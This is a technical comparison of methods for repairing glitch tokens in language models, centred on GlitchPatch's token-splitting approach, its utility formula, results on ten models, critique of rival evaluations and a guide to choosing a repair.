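Replacing a glitch token's embedding with a mixture of its neighbours' embeddings adds no work at run time. However, those embeddings contain information about other strings, so the mixture may not encode the glitch token's spelling. In a model with tied embeddings, the replacement also changes the token's output vector, which changes its score at every prediction.

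Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add small trained branches to the MLP blocks of the same later layers. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + g · AB

The gate *g* is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. In Llama 2 7B, W has 4,096 × 11,008 values, or about 45 million. A and B share an inner dimension of 4, so together they have 4 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 60,416 values. Branches on two matrices in each of ten layers add about 1.2 million values, or 0.02% of the model.

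The adapter is trained on requests to repeat each glitch token, paired with the correct answers, so it may learn the tokens' spellings, which GlitchProber's adjustments cannot provide. But *g* applies to the whole prompt, so one glitch token changes how the model processes every other word in it.

### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch replaces the glitch token's ID with the IDs of smaller tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model's weights. With "fortawesome", this produces the right answer without adding a space to the user's text.

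To find possible splits, the program numbers the positions between the bytes. "fortawesome" has 11 bytes, so the positions run from 0 to 11. If a normal token matches the bytes between two positions, the program links them. If "fort" and "awesome" are both normal tokens in the model's vocabulary, for example, the program links 0 to 4 and 4 to 11. Every route from 0 to 11 is a valid split. The string has ten places to cut, so it can have up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 valid splits.

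A token counts as normal here if the model passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks with it. The pieces that replace a glitch token can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, including tokens that BPE did not use to build it. Allowing only pieces from the token's merge history reduced the share of glitch tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B from 87.50% to 73.82%.

Testing every route would take too long, so the program first gives each one a rough score:

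J = Σ f(v) + 0.5 Σ f(u, v) + 0.02Δ

Here f(v) is the share of three short prompts that the model fails for piece *v*, f(u, v) is the same share for two neighbouring pieces, and Δ is the number of tokens the split adds. The program keeps the eight lowest-scoring routes, and none may add more than eight tokens.

Each of these routes must pass three check prompts, one for each task. The model then answers 12 further prompts about the string, such as spelling it backwards, picking it from a list or comparing its length with that of another string. From the answers, the program calculates the route's utility:

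U = N_fix / m − κ · N_reg / m₊ − λ · Δ / B

- *m* is the number of prompts, 12.
- m₊ is the number that the model answered correctly with the original token.
- N_fix is the number of wrong answers that the split corrects.
- N_reg is the number of correct answers that it spoils.
- *B* is the limit of eight added tokens.
- κ and λ are weights, set to 2 and 0.02.

Suppose the model answered 4 of the 12 prompts correctly with "fortawesome" as one token. The table compares two splits, using invented results.

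| Split | Corrected | Spoiled | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| fort + awesome | 7 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 7/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 1/8 = 0.081 |
| for + taw + esome | 5 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 5/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.412 |

The program accepts only splits with a utility above 0.05. Both qualify, and it picks the one with three pieces, even though that split gives 9 correct answers in total and "fort" and "awesome" give 10. It picks that split because one spoiled answer here lowers the utility as much as six corrected answers raise it, while the extra token barely lowers it.

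If the model failed all 12 prompts with the original token, m₊ is 0 and the formula is undefined. The program then leaves the token unchanged, even though it may be one of the worst in the vocabulary. Only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B failed all 12 prompts, perhaps because a model can guess the answers to some of the length questions. A team could choose splits for these tokens by hand.

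The program tests the winning split on four more prompts that it didn't use to choose the split. If the split fails any of them, the program keeps the original token. It doesn't try the runner-up, because testing several candidates on the same four prompts would make those prompts part of the selection, and a split could then pass by luck.

### Substitution at run time

The program saves each accepted split in a table that maps the original ID to its replacements. When a request arrives, the normal tokenizer runs first. The program then looks up each resulting ID once, replaces those listed in the table and passes the new sequence to the model. As in LiteToken, the substitution comes after all the merges, so longer words such as "Infrastructure" stay intact.

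The new sequence must decode to exactly the same bytes as the old one. If a token contains only part of a UTF-8 character, the program has to check it together with the neighbouring tokens that complete the character. If it can't confirm a match, it keeps the original IDs.

The repair applies only to user input. The token's output vector is still poor, so the model has to generate the string with smaller tokens. If it generates the glitch token anyway, that ID enters the input for the next prediction without passing through the table.

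### Results on ten models

*GlitchPatch* compares the four methods on ten open models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 entries. The fix rate is the share of glitch tokens for which the repaired model passes all three GlitchQuiz tasks. Accuracy is the average for five of the models on questions that contain glitch tokens and cover named things, copying and program code.

| Method | Mean fix rate | Accuracy | Preparation time | Added response time |
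|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 45.2% | – | – |
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 46.8% | 2.2 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 51.9% | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 57.9% | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 67.8% | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch reduced the average share of glitch tokens in a vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. Its fix rate ranged from 80.50% for Gemma 4 E4B to 91.04% for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers chose the settings using Qwen3.8-27B and kept them for the other nine models. The preparation times are for eight A100 graphics processors. The figure for added response time is based on one request in ten containing a listed token. Requests that contained one took 0.33% to 0.71% longer.

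Accuracy rose most for copying whole sentences, from 39.5% to 65.7%. For completing code that used a glitch token as a name, it rose from 52.6% to 68.3%. About a third of all answers were still wrong after the repair, although some of these errors may be due to the difficulty of the tasks.

Glitch tokens in a request can also raise the rate of unsafe answers. Tang and colleagues and *GlitchPatch* both report tests in which repairing the tokens lowered that rate.

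### Does "zero regression" mean no side effects?

In the same comparison, GlitchPatch broke none of the roughly 1.58 million normal tokens in the ten vocabularies. This follows from the design, since the table contains no normal tokens and the model receives the same IDs for them as before.

The other methods also broke very few normal tokens. GlitchCleaner broke the most, 713 across the ten models, or about 0.05%. Even this small number is odd, because the gate Fan and colleagues describe should leave the model unchanged when a prompt contains no glitch token. The version in the comparison may have worked differently.

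A replacement can still affect the words around it. To test this, the researchers put repaired tokens into 1,500 sentences, 500 for each of three models, and asked the models about other words in those sentences. GlitchPatch turned six wrong answers into correct ones and seven correct answers into wrong ones, so there was no sign of systematic harm. On four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, GlitchPatch changed the input for 489 questions, which improved five answers and made two worse.

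The regression count also leaves out tokens that were already on the glitch list. A token may be on that list only because the model miscounted its letters. If a replacement fixed the letter count but broke the spelling, the token would still be classed as unfixed rather than as a regression. The check prompts should prevent most such cases. In Qwen3.8-27B, about 1.7% of the glitch tokens received a replacement but still failed the final test.

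### Comparing the rivals' own results

The six GlitchPatch researchers ran all the competing methods themselves. Five of them had also worked on GlitchEdit, so they knew that method well. The other two methods did much better in their own papers than in these tests.

| Method | Fix rate in its own paper | Fix rate in *GlitchPatch* |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 50.06% (five models) | 24.63% (ten models) |
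| GlitchCleaner | 86.88% (five models) | 70.73% (ten models) |
| GlitchCleaner, Llama 3.1 8B only | 95.09% | 68.07% |

The averages come from different models, but the last row compares results for the same model. The 27-point gap there is larger than GlitchPatch's 17-point lead over GlitchCleaner on that model, so the ranking could depend on how the researchers set up the test.

The spelling and length tasks do not explain the lower figures. When the GlitchPatch researchers counted only tokens that failed the repetition task, GlitchCleaner's average was 68.3% and GlitchProber's was 22.9%, slightly lower than before. Fan and colleagues left out partial UTF-8 tokens, but these make up at most 6% of the Llama 3.1 8B tokens on the GlitchPatch list.

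The wording of the prompts is a more likely explanation. Fan and colleagues trained the adapter with the same prompt template they had used to find the glitch tokens, so a high score could partly reflect practice with that wording. GlitchQuiz uses different wording. The lower figure is probably the better guide for someone running a chatbot, since users won't stick to one template.

Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's fix rates from its original paper instead of rerunning the repair on their own list of tokens. The original paper had counted 6,425 glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B, while their list had 4,743. Their claimed lead of more than 30 points therefore comes from comparing results on different sets of tokens.

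They did measure GlitchProber's side effects, which were severe in one model. Yi-6B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 40.71% to 11.22%. On Llama 2, their simple version of GlitchProber reduced the speed from 66 tokens per second to 12, a far larger slowdown than the 9.2% in *GlitchPatch*, while GlitchCleaner ran at 63 tokens per second. Slowdowns like these depend heavily on the software, so a team should measure them on its own system.

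### What the fix rate leaves out

GlitchPatch searches for splits that help the model repeat, spell and count, and GlitchQuiz then tests it on the same three tasks. The prompts are different, but this overlap still gives GlitchPatch an advantage over a method trained only to repeat strings. Its fix rate on repetition alone is 82.2%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on counting letters. The improvement on questions and program code is better evidence, because the search did not use those tasks.

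Some tokens on the list may also be borderline cases that failed a single prompt, and almost any change to the input could make them pass. The researchers could have measured this by slightly rewording the test while keeping the original tokens.

GlitchPatch can't repair a token that has no other split. In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 glitch tokens (5%) had none, mostly single bytes and other short units. The fix rate was 85.4% for tokens with one to three possible splits and 98.7% for those with more than 50. Long strings are therefore usually easier to repair than short ones.

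The table is valid for only one tokenizer and one set of weights. Fine-tuning can change how the model handles the original token or its replacements, so the team has to rebuild the table for every new version. For the ten models, this took between 22 minutes and about two hours.

### Choosing a repair

A team with only a few confirmed glitch tokens doesn't need the full search. It can try several splits of each token, test them with prompts from its own application and save the best splits in a small table. Replacing a token with the two pieces that BPE merged to form it fails more often than it works, so each replacement needs its own test.

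GlitchEdit and GlitchCleaner are most useful for tokens that have no other split, or when the serving software cannot change token IDs. Both need full testing before release because they alter the model. GlitchProber is hard to recommend for production because it has a low fix rate and lowers some models' scores, but it may help researchers study what goes wrong inside the network.

| Access | Urgency | Number of glitch tokens | Suggested repair |
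|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Immediate | A few | Rewrite the text or use placeholders |
| Text only | Any | Many | Report them to the provider, and use another model for exact copying |
| Token IDs | Same day | A few | Choose and test replacement splits by hand |
| Token IDs, with processors for testing | Within days | Hundreds or thousands | Build a GlitchPatch table |
| Weights | Next release | A few with no other split | Edit their embeddings with GlitchEdit |
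| Weights and model code | Next release | Many, if the software can't replace IDs | Train a GlitchCleaner adapter |
| Full training process | Next model | Any | Clean the data and train a new tokenizer |
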